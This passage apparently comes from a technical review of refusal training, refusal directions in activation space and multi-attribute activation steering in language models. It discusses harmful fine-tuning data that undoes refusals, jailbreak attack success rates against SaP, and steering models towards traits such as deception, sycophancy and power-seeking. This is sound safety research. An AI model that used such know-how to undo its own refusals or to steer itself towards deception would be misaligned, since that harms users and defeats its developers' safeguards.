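Suppose that helpfulness and harmlessness each have a weight of 0.5, $\tau = 1$, and a reply has an advantage of 2 on helpfulness and $-3$ on harmlessness. The ordinary weighted sum is $-0.5$, so training would discourage the reply. The lenient rule multiplies the $-3$ by 0.24, which raises the total to $+0.64$, so training encourages the reply. The rule can also encourage a needless refusal that scores well on harmlessness. Its leniency towards harmful replies is a serious drawback for refusal targets, because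 dangerous answers often score well on every other preference.

Tan and colleagues justify the leniency by distinguishing good stopping points from traps. They define a stationary point as a trap if a step that harms some preference $k$ would bring the others a large combined gain. But the weighted gradients of the rewards $J_k$ add up to zero at a stationary point, so the others' combined gradient is $-w_k\nabla J_k$ and their largest possible gain is $w_k\|\nabla J_k\|$. This gain is large wherever a preference still has a sizeable gradient. Ordinary compromises between conflicting preferences therefore count as traps, whether or not a better solution lies beyond them.

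The experimental results for Pareto-lenient consensus are more favourable. In a test on fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, a language model judge gave it 5.7 for helpfulness and 9.3 for harmlessness, compared with 5.2 and 8.9 for GAPO, a method based on MGDA. Results were similar for a 1-billion-parameter model. The baselines didn't include reinforcement learning on a plain weighted sum of the rewards, so the scores don't show whether leniency helped. Two other baselines also seem to have swapped labels, since the model supposedly trained only for helpfulness was the least helpful.

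### Protecting refusals from a customer's data

Many companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and a few harmful examples in that data can undo the model's refusals. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats the customer's task and safety as two objectives and gives safety priority. Let $g_u$ be the gradient of the customer's task and $g_s$ the safety gradient. If their dot product is negative, SafeGrad applies PCGrad's projection to $g_u$ but leaves $g_s$ unchanged. Otherwise it keeps both gradients as they are. In either case, it then adds $\rho g_s$ to the result for $g_u$, with $\rho = 1$ by default, and steps against the sum. A small step therefore always lowers the safety loss, but it may raise the loss on the customer's task. NSPO has the opposite priority, since it protects general ability from safety training.

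The safety loss measures how far the model's probabilities for all possible next words have moved from those of the original model on 100 harmful prompts, rather than only the probability of a fixed refusal. The two models are identical at the start of fine-tuning, so the loss and its gradient are zero. Once the model drifts, the gradient becomes nonzero and pushes it back toward the original.

Yi and colleagues measured the cosine between the two gradients as they increased the share of harmful examples. It was 0.02 with clean data, $-0.05$ with 25% harmful examples and $-0.16$ with only harmful examples. The next table shows how often fine-tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B-IT gave unsafe answers to harmful prompts. The last column shows accuracy on the customer's task, classifying the sentiment of short texts, averaged over five shares of harmful data.

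| Method | 5% harmful data | 10% | 25% | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.9% | 51.0% | 53.8% | 94.3% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 3.1% | 16.7% | 37.5% | 94.2% |
| Safety prompt restored after training | 3.7% | 7.3% | 19.7% | 93.4% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 3.9% | 4.2% | 93.7% |

SafeGrad was the only method that remained effective as the harmful share grew, with a loss of about half a point of accuracy, but the projection may not explain this result. At a cosine of $-0.05$, projection removes only 0.25% of the customer gradient's squared length, although single batches may conflict more than the average. SafeGrad also gives the safety gradient full weight at every step, whereas the 100 safety examples mixed into 1,000 customer examples make up only 9% of the data. That difference, or the richer safety loss, could explain much of the gap. The two measures also wouldn't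 detect over-refusal, because a sentiment test contains no harmless requests that look dangerous.

### One linear limit per facet

The methods so far turn safety into a loss and trade it off against other losses. A developer could instead set limits that the model must not cross. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, do this with a *polytope*, a region bounded by flat sides called *facets*. If $f$ is a list of features computed from the model's activations, the safe region contains every $f$ with

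$$\phi_k \cdot f \le \xi_k \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, K .$$

Each facet is one linear limit, with a direction $\phi_k$ and a threshold $\xi_k$. In two dimensions, the limits could be $x \le 1$, $y \le 1$ and $x + y \le 1.5$. The point $(1.4, 0.9)$ violates the first and third. Moving it to $(1, 0.9)$ satisfies the first limit but not the third, while moving it to $(0.6, 0.9)$ satisfies all three.

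An allowed region bounded by facets, each of which sets a limit on activations, is a natural model for many refusal targets because an activation has to satisfy every limit at once. If the existing facets stay fixed, adding one can only shrink the region. A new facet for fraud can't readmit anything that the weapons facet excluded, whereas a gradient step for one target can undo a step for another. However, over-refusal can accumulate. If each of 38 facets wrongly excludes 0.5% of harmless requests and the errors are independent, together they exclude 17%. If all the facets make the same errors, the total stays at 0.5%. With enough facets, the region could become empty.

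The method, SaP, learns its facets from examples labelled only safe or unsafe. A small added network, the *concept encoder*, first turns the activations at one layer into sparse features, most of which are zero for any given text. With a safety margin $\kappa$, and with $[a]_+$ meaning $a$ if it is positive and zero otherwise, the main loss terms are

$$\text{safe: } \sum_{k=1}^{K} [\kappa + \phi_k \cdot f - \xi_k]_+ , \qquad \text{unsafe: } [\kappa - \phi_z \cdot f + \xi_z]_+ .$$

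Safe text must satisfy every facet, but unsafe text has to violate only the facet $z$ that the algorithm assigns to it. Different facets can therefore cover different kinds of harm. Before the model writes each word, SaP checks the activations and, if they are outside the region, looks for the smallest change that brings them back. It takes only a few approximate steps towards that solution, so the final activations may not satisfy every limit.

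The researchers trained SaP on successful types of attack and tested it against nine attacks. The attacks' average success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral-8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% on Qwen2-1.5B, with almost no change in MMLU scores. On Ministral, SaP often made the answers to attacks incoherent, so some attacks failed because the model produced gibberish rather than a refusal. MMLU doesn't test over-refusal, so it is unknown whether SaP makes the models refuse more harmless requests.

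### Do facets correspond to kinds of harm?

To find out what the facets had learned, the researchers ran SaP on 330,000 labelled sentences from BeaverTails, which covers 14 categories of harm that the training had not used. For each category, they measured how much information each facet's violations gave about whether a sentence was unsafe. Without the concept encoder, a single facet could be among the most informative for eight categories. With it, the strongest links were more often between one facet and one category.

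They also masked words in sentences about child abuse to see which facets responded. One facet responded mainly to kidnapping, another to sexual content and a third to bullying. So facets can specialise without being assigned particular harms, and can divide harm more finely than the official categories do. However, the researchers rescaled the scores so that the best facet for each category scored 1, which makes the scores relative and hides how well even that facet detects the harm.

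More facets helped up to a point. On Llama2-7B, 20 facets were enough to bring the success rate of seven attacks below 0.1%, while the other two models improved up to about 30. In a separate test on the BeaverTails categories, Ministral's average accuracy at telling safe from unsafe text was 76.8% with one facet and 82.5% with 40, so one facet, a single linear limit, achieved most of the accuracy. Many facets also stayed inactive during training, so a polytope with 40 facets may have far fewer limits that affect the model.

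These tests varied the number of facets and kept the harms the same. They don't show how many facets a developer would need for each new refusal target, or whether a facet trained for one target would keep working after the developer retrained the polytope with more targets. The "only shrinks" guarantee doesn't cover retraining, because retraining can move all the facets.

### How many safety objectives the studies varied

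The number of objectives in these experiments can give a misleading impression of how many refusal targets they tested.

| Method | What the training balanced | Separate safety objectives |
|---|---|---|
| GOAL | Refusing harmful requests, answering ordinary and dangerous-looking ones | 1 |
| RACO | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1 |
| Pareto-lenient consensus | Helpfulness, harmlessness and humour | 1 |
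| SafeGrad | A customer's task and safety | 1 |
| SaP | Up to 60 facets, learned from one safe-or-unsafe label | 1 |

Researchers outside safety combine more objectives. For example, in *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used gradient projection with five rewards for explaining terms in online shop listings.

A single harmlessness score can improve while refusals in one category get worse, just as a pooled forget loss can improve while the model relearns one of the targets. Researchers could test this directly by giving each of BeaverTails' 14 categories its own loss. They could train the same model separately with a weighted sum, RACO and a shared refusal subspace, then compare the worst category as well as the average. With helpfulness included, RACO would need 15 gradients per step instead of two.

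## How different kinds of refusal are represented

A developer who trains on one harmlessness score treats many refusal targets as a single target. This makes sense if the model uses the same mechanism for every refusal, but is risky if each kind of refusal has its own. To test whether the mechanism is shared, researchers have computed a refusal direction for each kind and compared the directions.

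*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) traces this work to Arditi and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that one direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses harmful requests. But the 2024 study pooled all kinds of harm before computing the direction, so it would have produced one direction however many refusal mechanisms the models had.

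*Domain-Specificity of Refusal Representations in Large Language Models* (Tucker and Leon, 2026) computed refusal directions for separate fields of knowledge and concluded that the refusal direction is universal. However, it studied only refusals of harmful requests, and models also refuse for other reasons.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues sorted prompts from four public benchmarks into 11 groups. Seven concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes, and professional advice that the model isn't qualified to give. The other four contain requests that are incomplete, ambiguous, beyond the model's abilities, or addressed to it as if it were human.

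Each group's refusal direction was computed from 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 ordinary ones. Directions computed from different prompts in the same group had average cosine similarities of 0.97 to 0.99, so sampling error can't explain large differences between groups.

In Gemma-2-9B, cosines between groups were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a clustering algorithm separated the seven safety and policy groups from the other four. The averages below come from the published cosines for all 55 pairs of groups.

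| Pair of directions | Average cosine | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Both safety or policy | 0.71 | 0.39 to 0.92 |
| Both from the other four groups | 0.64 | 0.46 to 0.80 |
| One of each | 0.42 | −0.06 to 0.72 |

The same cosines imply that the first singular axis captures 61% of the directions' total squared length, so that axis alone would miss 39%. The second axis captures 17%, and the other nine share the remaining 22%.

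A cosine of 0.5 is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems, because ten of the 11 groups use the same pool of ordinary prompts. Suppose the average activations for hate speech, incomplete requests and ordinary prompts are all equally far apart. These three points form an equilateral triangle, and both refusal directions start at the point for ordinary prompts, so they are 60 degrees apart. Their cosine is therefore 0.5 even if the two kinds of refusal have nothing else in common. The cosine of 0.92 between hate speech and help with crimes is much better evidence of a shared component.

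Subject matter alone probably doesn't explain the differences between the directions. Joad and colleagues used a language model to label the prompts by subject and merged the labels into 18 subjects. Every group of prompts covered many subjects, and politics and law appeared in all 11 groups.

### Different directions, similar effects

Joad and colleagues then added each direction to Gemma's activations at increasing strength and tested the model on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The table shows five of the 11 directions. Each cell gives the share of harmful prompts refused, then the share of harmless prompts refused.

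| Direction | Strength 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 95%, 22% | 98%, 66% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Unqualified advice | 94%, 29% | 98%, 82% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| General safety | 95%, 25% | 97%, 59% | 100%, 99% | 100%, 100% |
| Treating the model as human | 95%, 24% | 95%, 38% | 100%, 66% | 100%, 97% |
| Incomplete requests | 94%, 20% | 92%, 38% | 94%, 47% | 98%, 88% |

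Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act like a single control, producing nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Results at high strength were similar in Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B, except that the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect.

The 11 directions had different effects at equal strength. At strength 30, over-refusal ranged from 38% to 82%. Differences are hard to detect at the highest strength because the model refuses almost everything, whichever direction is used. No direction avoided the trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. Every setting at which Gemma refused at least 98% of harmful prompts also made it refuse at least 56% of harmless ones.

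It is unclear how much the weakest setting changed the model. Joad and colleagues report refusal rates of 50% for both harmful and harmless prompts without steering, because they chose equal numbers of prompts that the model had refused and answered. But their detailed results for Llama start at 44% for harmful prompts and 26% for harmless ones.

A simple model shows how different directions can have the same effect. Suppose a language model refuses an input with activation $x$ whenever the score $w \cdot x$ exceeds a threshold. Adding a direction $r$ with strength $\alpha$ changes the score to

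$$w \cdot (x + \alpha r) = w \cdot x + \alpha\,(w \cdot r).$$

The score rises by the same amount for every input, harmful or harmless. With $w = (1, 0)$, the directions $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$ both raise it by $0.6\alpha$, although their cosine is $-0.28$. A direction whose dot product with $w$ is smaller needs a higher strength to have the same effect, which could explain why over-refusal rose more slowly for incomplete requests. The part of a direction perpendicular to $w$ doesn't affect the decision to refuse, but it can affect other things, such as the wording.

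The wording of the refusals did change with the direction used. When Joad and colleagues added the direction for requests that treat the model as human, all 25 of Gemma's refusals in one test cited its limitations as an AI. When they added the direction for unqualified advice, all 25 cited safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where safety was the most common reason given with nine of the 11 directions.

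The experimenters also tried to change the reason for a refusal while keeping the subject the same. They rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, recomputed the direction and added it to Gemma. Refusals citing the model's limitations rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Five other rewrites changed the number of refusals giving the intended reason by seven or fewer, so this method only partly controls the wording.

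These tests don't show whether the hate-speech direction raises refusals of hate speech more than refusals of other harmful requests, because the results pool all the harmful prompts. The tests also add the same vector to every input, whereas training can make a model respond differently to different inputs. The single knob may therefore be partly a result of the method.

### A shared core and specific features

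Joad and colleagues used *sparse autoencoders* to look for the components of these directions. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few *features* from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction and is inactive on most inputs. The dictionaries for Gemma had 16,384 features per layer.

Each feature's score was the share of refused harmful prompts on which it was active, minus the share of answered harmless prompts on which it was active. A feature active on 80% of the refused prompts and 10% of the answered ones would score 0.7. Averaging the directions of a group's ten highest-scoring features gave a new direction. As before, adding this direction raised both refusal and over-refusal.

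Some high-scoring features recurred across the groups, while others were specific to one kind of refusal, such as refusing requests for targeted abuse or for drawings. Joad and colleagues describe this as a shared core with a tail of specialised features. If the original directions are different mixtures of the same core features, that would explain why they have similar effects despite the angles between them.

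The size of the core is uncertain. Joad and colleagues listed the 1,000 highest-scoring features for each group and report that between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, appear in all 11 lists. That is impossible given their other results, because the overlap between pairs of lists ranged from 767 to 977 features in the middle layer they examined.

Even these overlaps may be inflated. In an autoencoder of the same size for the same layer, only about 91 features are active at a time. A list of 1,000 features may therefore include many that hardly distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. If many scores are tied at zero, a fixed rule for breaking ties would put the same features on every list.

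The shared features also don't have fixed meanings. An annotating model labelled one of them as requests about missing or external content when given examples from all the groups, but as requests for malware and private information when given only examples about crimes.

### Ignorance, safety and questions about the model

To compare two kinds of refusal more closely, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. In each set, the model should refuse one prompt because it can't know the answer and another because answering would be unsafe. Each of these is paired with a similar but answerable prompt for comparison.

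The knowledge and safety directions had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 in six models, three of which the researchers had trained further on both kinds of refusal. These cosines somewhat overstate the similarity because they come from the layer where the two directions were most alike. But they are well above the equilateral triangle's 0.5, so they are better evidence of a shared component than the typical cosines between Joad and colleagues' groups.

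The sharing between safety and knowledge refusals was uneven. A classifier trained to separate safety refusals from their matched prompts was 80–86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%.

The parts specific to each kind of refusal became distinct only in the last few layers. Son and colleagues suggest that the model first selects refusal and then the reason for it. They also identified the words that each direction makes more likely. The shared part favoured words such as "sorry", while the difference between the two directions contrasted "presently" with words such as "illegal" and "privacy".

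Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, studied a kind of refusal missing from the 11 groups, where the model refuses to reveal its hidden instructions. In Gemma-2-9B, the direction separating requests for these instructions from neutral questions was about 75 degrees from the direction for harmful requests (a cosine of 0.25). The cosine was 0.28 in the 2-billion-parameter version.

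The 75-degree angle between the two refusal directions is uncertain because Khindkar and Povarova fitted each direction to only ten prompts of each type. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, many different directions separate such small groups perfectly. When they used a second method to compute the harmful-request direction from the same prompts, the result was 47 degrees from the first. Some of the 75 degrees may therefore come from the method rather than from a difference between the two kinds of refusal.

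The researchers then added a harmful-request direction while the model responded to questions about its instructions. The model still refused more than 80% of the questions, but words and phrases typical of safety refusals rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same size, the rate was 2.2 or less. Part of the increase reflects stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", which the researchers counted as safety wording. The reverse experiment had a much smaller effect. As in Joad and colleagues' experiment, the direction changed how the model refused.

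### Refusal cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, didn't start from categories of request. They used gradient descent to search for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. These regions are *cones*. If $b_1, \dots, b_N$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, the cone contains every combination

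$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \quad \text{with } \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

except zero. A subspace would also allow negative $\lambda_i$, but those could push the model away from refusing. In two dimensions, with $b_1 = (1, 0)$ and $b_2 = (0, 1)$, the cone is the quarter of the plane where both coordinates are positive or zero.

The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. As they added dimensions, the least effective directions in the cone got weaker, and this happened sooner in smaller models. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) also reports refusal subspaces of several dimensions, including in Qwen 3 reasoning models. How the subspaces found by different methods relate to each other is still unclear.

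Wollschläger and colleagues used the same training targets for every axis and didn't match the axes to categories, so the five dimensions don't correspond to five kinds of refusal. Two directions drawn at random from a five-dimensional cone have an average cosine similarity of 0.70, almost the same as the average among the safety and policy groups. Directions can therefore differ that much and still promote refusal.

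A cone can exist even if there is only one refusal mechanism. In the simple model with a single score $w \cdot x$, five perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of 0.45 with $w$, so adding any of them would promote refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues provide more direct evidence by testing whether directions affect each other. Changing the activations along one of two perpendicular directions changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers. Perpendicular directions don't interfere in the layer where the change is made, but later layers can mix them.

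Two directions meet their stricter condition, *representational independence*, if intervening on either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged in every layer examined. They found several refusal directions that approximately met this condition, though those found later had less influence on refusal. This suggests models have more than one mechanism for refusing, even if these mechanisms don't match a developer's categories.

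### Mistaken refusals

Over-refusal seems to have a different geometry from correct refusal. One of Joad and colleagues' 11 groups is called over-refusal, but they describe it as a contrast between unsafe prompts and harmless ones that look similar, so its direction separates real danger from apparent danger. They also compared harmless prompts the model had refused with harmless ones it had answered. The resulting direction had a cosine of only about 0.10 with the direction for harmful requests.

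In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) made a similar comparison in Llama-3.1-8B and found a cosine of 0.41. They used harmless tasks, such as translation or sentiment analysis, on text that sounds dangerous. The direction for harmful requests was nearly the same across tasks, while the over-refusal direction varied. Wrongly refused prompts also stayed close to answered prompts from the same task instead of forming a separate group.

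A single adjustment could increase refusal of both harmful and harmless prompts, because a strong push towards refusal makes the model refuse harmless prompts whatever they are about. But without such a push, the model may refuse a translation request and a sentiment question for different reasons. A developer who wants to reduce over-refusal may therefore need training examples from many tasks, because fixing it in translation may not fix it elsewhere.

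### Adding a category or tightening one

Because of the shared component, adding a similar refusal category should require little additional change to the model. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes have a cosine of 0.92, so 84% of the squared length of either direction lies along the other, and adding the second category contributes only the remaining 16%. The direction for incomplete requests is less similar to the rest. Even relative to its closest match, the direction for ambiguous requests, 53% of its squared length is new. The GOAL experiment is also consistent with small additions, since a few axes captured most of the refusal gradients.

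The same overlap makes it harder to tighten refusal in one category alone, because leaving a similar direction untouched takes a larger change, as with protected neighbours in image generators. Moving activations along the hate-speech direction but not the crime direction takes a change 2.5 times as large as one made without regard to the crime direction. The larger change puts other behaviour at greater risk, including the ordinary abilities that shared directions with safety in Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments.

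When the directions for two kinds of refusal have a cosine of 0.25, as those for harmful requests and questions about the model's instructions do, shifting the model along one but not the other requires a change only 3% larger than if the directions were orthogonal. Separate control can still fail, because if both directions feed into the same decision to refuse, a change along one can make the model refuse more requests of every kind.

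### How training shapes the geometry

Developers may be able to influence how much of their representation different refusals share. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) linked the concentrated refusal geometry of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model to training examples in which refusals begin with the same words. More varied openings could raise the *stable rank* of the gradients and activation changes. Stable rank is the total squared length of a set of vectors divided by the part along their first singular axis. It is 1 if all the vectors lie along one line, and about 1.6 for Joad and colleagues' 11 directions.

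Khindkar and Povarova also cite a 2026 study by Alagharu and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model to mark each category of refusal with its own special token. After this training, the categories had separable directions. A developer who wants to adjust categories separately might therefore train the model to distinguish them, though this would make the joint subspace larger.

Different kinds of refusal can interfere with each other during training even when they share a direction. When Son and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on knowledge refusals and then on safety refusals, it refused 32% of harmless prompts that look dangerous. In the opposite order, it refused 84%, close to the original model's 83%. When trained on both together, it refused 36%, but its MMLU score fell to 62%, compared with 70% when knowledge refusals came first.

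## Steering several behaviours at once

Adding a refusal direction to Gemma's activations made it refuse more, without changing its weights. Engineers use the same operation, called *activation steering*, to control a model's personality and the tone, language and length of its replies. They can switch it on for one reply and off for the next, so it is an easy way to test whether one model can combine several behaviours.

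The usual recipe is *contrastive activation addition* (CAA). An engineer computes a *steering vector* for an attribute in the same way as a refusal direction, for example by subtracting the average activation for long-winded answers from the average for concise answers to the same questions. While the model writes, the engineer adds a multiple of this vector to the activation $h$ at a chosen layer. With $K$ attributes, the natural extension is a per-target formulation that adds all the vectors:

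$$h' = h + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k v_k ,$$

where $\alpha_k$ sets the strength of attribute $k$.

### Why the sum goes wrong

*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured the vectors that go into such sums in Llama-3.2-3B. For personality traits, the longest vector was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7 but 1.4 to 1.6 times as long at two later layers. The trait with the longest vector changed from layer to layer. For tones of voice at layer 14, the cosine between the concise and expert vectors was $-0.45$, and the cosine between the casual and empathetic vectors was 0.46.

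If the vectors all have length 1, adding the concise and expert vectors moves the activation by only 0.55 along each, while adding the casual and empathetic vectors moves it by 1.46 along each. Unequal lengths make the cancellation worse. If two vectors have a cosine of $-0.45$ and lengths 1 and 2.8, their sum moves the activation by $1 - 2.8 \times 0.45 = -0.26$ along the shorter one, so the output has less of that attribute than it would without steering.

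An engineer can solve part of this problem by scaling the vectors to length 1 and solving $K$ linear equations for the coefficients that move the activation equally far along every vector. For the concise and expert vectors, both coefficients are 1.8. But the combined push has a length of 1.9, compared with 1.4 for two perpendicular vectors, so it takes the activation further from the values the model normally computes. The engineer also still has to choose how far to push each attribute.

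Adding vectors can work when they barely overlap. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) added each vector at the layer where it worked best alone. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, they added a vector for the output language at layer 6 and one for conciseness at layer 14. Across four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, the two vectors had cosines near zero, with a slight positive correlation in late layers. The steered models could give short answers in another language, but results varied widely between languages and were generally worse than those from asking for a brief answer in that language.

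Kang and colleagues attribute the variation to the late-layer correlation and suggest that low cosine similarity predicts which vectors will combine well. But they compare both vectors at the same layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the language vector passes through eight layers before the conciseness vector is added, and those layers can turn two perpendicular changes into overlapping ones.

### How ORBIT works

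ORBIT replaces the sum with a subspace formulation. It needs no training beyond collecting the example activations, and it has five steps.

1. **Build a plane for each attribute.** The first axis is the CAA vector. The second is the main direction in which the differences between paired examples vary, adjusted to be perpendicular to the first.
2. **Merge the planes.** Singular value decomposition turns all $2K$ axes into one perpendicular basis $E$. ORBIT drops an axis only if its singular value is less than a millionth of the largest, so the joint subspace almost always keeps all $2K$ dimensions.
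3. **Compute a gate for each token.** Let $b_k$ be attribute $k$'s first axis, scaled to length 1. The gate is $g_k = \max(0, -h \cdot b_k)$, which is zero if the activation already leans towards the attribute.
4. **Choose a target direction.** This is $t = \sum_k g_k b_k$, scaled to length 1. If every gate is zero, ORBIT leaves the token alone.
5. **Rotate the activation.** ORBIT splits $h$ into the part inside the subspace, $h_{\text{in}} = EE^\top h$, and the rest. It points the inside part at the target without changing its length:

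$$h' = (h - h_{\text{in}}) + \|h_{\text{in}}\|\, t .$$

ORBIT repeats this at two points in every block of the network, whereas CAA usually acts at one layer. The activation's total length stays the same, so the changes can't build up in size as they do when an engineer adds a vector at every layer.

In a two-dimensional example that ignores the second axes, the concise direction is $(1, 0)$ and the expert direction is $(-0.45, 0.89)$. If $h_{\text{in}} = (-1, -2)$, the gates are 1 for concise and 1.34 for expert, and the rotation gives $(0.71, 2.12)$. The components along both directions rise, from $-1$ to 0.71 for concise and from $-1.34$ to 1.57 for expert.

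The rule can also overshoot. Suppose $h_{\text{in}} = (-0.1, 3)$, which leans strongly towards expert and very slightly away from concise. Only the concise gate opens, so the target is the concise direction, and the rotation gives $(3, 0)$. The expert component falls from 2.7 to $-1.35$, so the next intervention point may push the token back towards expert. Ghasemi and colleagues describe the correction as proportional to the misalignment, but step 4 scales the target to length 1, so the gates determine the mix of attributes but not the size of the rotation.

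After the rotation, an optional *boost* adds $\alpha \sum_k g_k \delta_k$, where $\delta_k$ is the average difference between examples with and without attribute $k$, projected onto that attribute's plane. This difference is the CAA vector, which already lies in the plane, so the boost is ordinary vector addition with a gate.

Most of the gain seems to come from the boost. For pairs of traits in Qwen2.5-7B, the average score for the target traits was 2.13 out of 10 without steering, 2.43 with rotation alone and 3.51 with both rotation and the boost at its calibrated strength. The published ablation doesn't include the boost without rotation, so it can't show whether the joint subspace is better than a gated sum.

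### Tests with one, two and three attributes

Ghasemi and colleagues tested ORBIT on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with two sets of attributes, tones and traits. The tones were expert, empathetic, cautious, casual and concise. The traits were deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy (flattering the user). They tried every combination of one, two or three attributes within each set. GPT-4o-Mini scored each attribute from 0 to 10 and coherence from 0 to 100.

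An average score can rise because one attribute dominates, so they also report a *geometric gain*. If $\Delta_k$ is the change in attribute $k$'s score, the size of the gain is

$$\big(|\Delta_1| \times \dots \times |\Delta_K|\big)^{1/K},$$

and its sign is positive only if every attribute improved. Changes of $+4$ and $+1$ give a gain of 2, while $+4$ and $-1$ give $-2$. Negative values are hard to compare, because changes of $-1$ and $-1$ give $-1$, which looks better than $+4$ and $-1$.

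The table averages the published results over the three models.

| Attributes | Score: unsteered | CAA | ORBIT | Geometric gain: CAA | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tone | 3.9 | 6.1 | 6.4 | +2.79 | +3.00 |
| 2 tones | 5.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | +0.63 | +1.05 |
| 3 tones | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.7 | −0.07 | +0.28 |
| 1 trait | 1.4 | 2.6 | 3.5 | +2.32 | +3.34 |
| 2 traits | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.6 | +0.57 | +1.76 |
| 3 traits | 1.9 | 2.1 | 3.6 | +0.39 | +0.94 |

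ORBIT's advantage is large on traits but nearly disappears on tones with three attributes, where CAA scored slightly higher on two of the three models. K-Steering, which trains a classifier and follows its gradients, barely changed the scores with two or more attributes. Coherence was 84 to 90 with ORBIT and 84 to 89 with CAA, compared with 90 to 94 without steering. Accuracy on six small tests of general ability mostly stayed within three percentage points of the original.

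The unsteered scores rise with the number of attributes, even though every attribute appears equally often at each number. The judge apparently gives higher scores when it rates several attributes together, so comparisons are fair only within a row.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the attribute that did worst in a set of three tones lost about one point on average with both ORBIT and CAA. With three traits, the worst one gained 0.24 with ORBIT and lost 0.14 with CAA. The paper also reports the share of targeted attributes that improved, but the figures in its text and table differ. For two traits in this model, ORBIT's share is 57% in the text and 81% in the table.

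Another test steered Llama-3.1-8B towards four or five tones at once. ORBIT scored 5.16 with four tones and 4.90 with five, ahead of CAA's 4.64 and 4.58, but its coherence fell to 82 with five. The paper gives no unsteered scores for this test. The same model scored 5.16 without steering when the judge rated three tones, so ORBIT may not have improved the average with five. Some of the tones also conflict, since few answers are both casual and expert.

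### Turning the vectors into axes

A method from October 2026 treats each trait as a coordinate. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, make two changes to CAA. The first is to set an activation's position along a steering vector instead of pushing it by a fixed amount. If $u$ is the vector scaled to length 1 and $\tau$ is the desired position, then

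$$x' = x + (\tau - u \cdot x)\,u .$$

Every activation ends at the same position along $u$, wherever it started.

As with successive projections, a second adjustment can undo the first if the vectors overlap. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the vectors for power-seeking and for coordinating with other AIs have a cosine of 0.87. If an engineer starts from zero, sets the position along the power-seeking vector to 1, and then sets the position along the coordination vector to $-1$, the position along the power-seeking vector ends at $-0.63$.

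The second change removes this dependence on order. The method writes the part of the activation inside the joint subspace as a combination of the steering vectors, $z_1u_1 + \dots + z_Ku_K$, and changes the coefficients $z_k$. In these coordinates the vectors act as perpendicular axes, so changing one coefficient leaves the others unchanged. The part of the activation outside the subspace stays the same, as in ORBIT.

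However, later layers receive the activation, not its coordinates. Coefficients of 1 for power and $-1$ for coordination give $u_1 - u_2$, which has a component of only 0.13 along the power vector and $-0.13$ along the coordination vector. To make these components 1 and $-1$, the activation would have to move 3.9 units. So the coordinates can be fully separate while the two traits still move together in the activation that later layers receive.

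Ogasawara and colleagues measured how much one trait's score varied as they changed another's setting. The score is the difference between the model's raw scores for the answer that shows the trait and the answer that doesn't. For pairs with cosines of 0.62 to 0.87, the average variation was 1.51 with addition and 0.83 with the full method. Setting positions without the change of coordinates gave 0.98 for the trait set first and 0.36 for the trait set second, an average of 0.67. The change of coordinates therefore spread the interference equally between the traits but didn't reduce it.

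The range over which they could steer a trait roughly doubled, from 1.6–1.8 to 3.2–3.5, and most of this increase also came from setting positions. On Llama-3.1-8B, they steered towards truthful, less toxic and less biased answers. Setting positions alone scored 84%, 96% and 72% on the three tests, and adding the change of coordinates lowered each score by one to six points.

No experiment compares the October method directly with ORBIT. The October method acts at one layer and lets an engineer choose a level for each trait. ORBIT acts throughout the network and selects which attributes to steer at each token.

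### When two traits share meaning

Changing the coordinates can't separate traits that are hard to separate in the examples. Ogasawara and colleagues tried to make a model less sycophantic without making it less warm, as a developer of a therapy chatbot might want.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Less sycophancy, more warmth: addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
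| Less sycophancy, more warmth: full October method | 51.5 | 43.0 |

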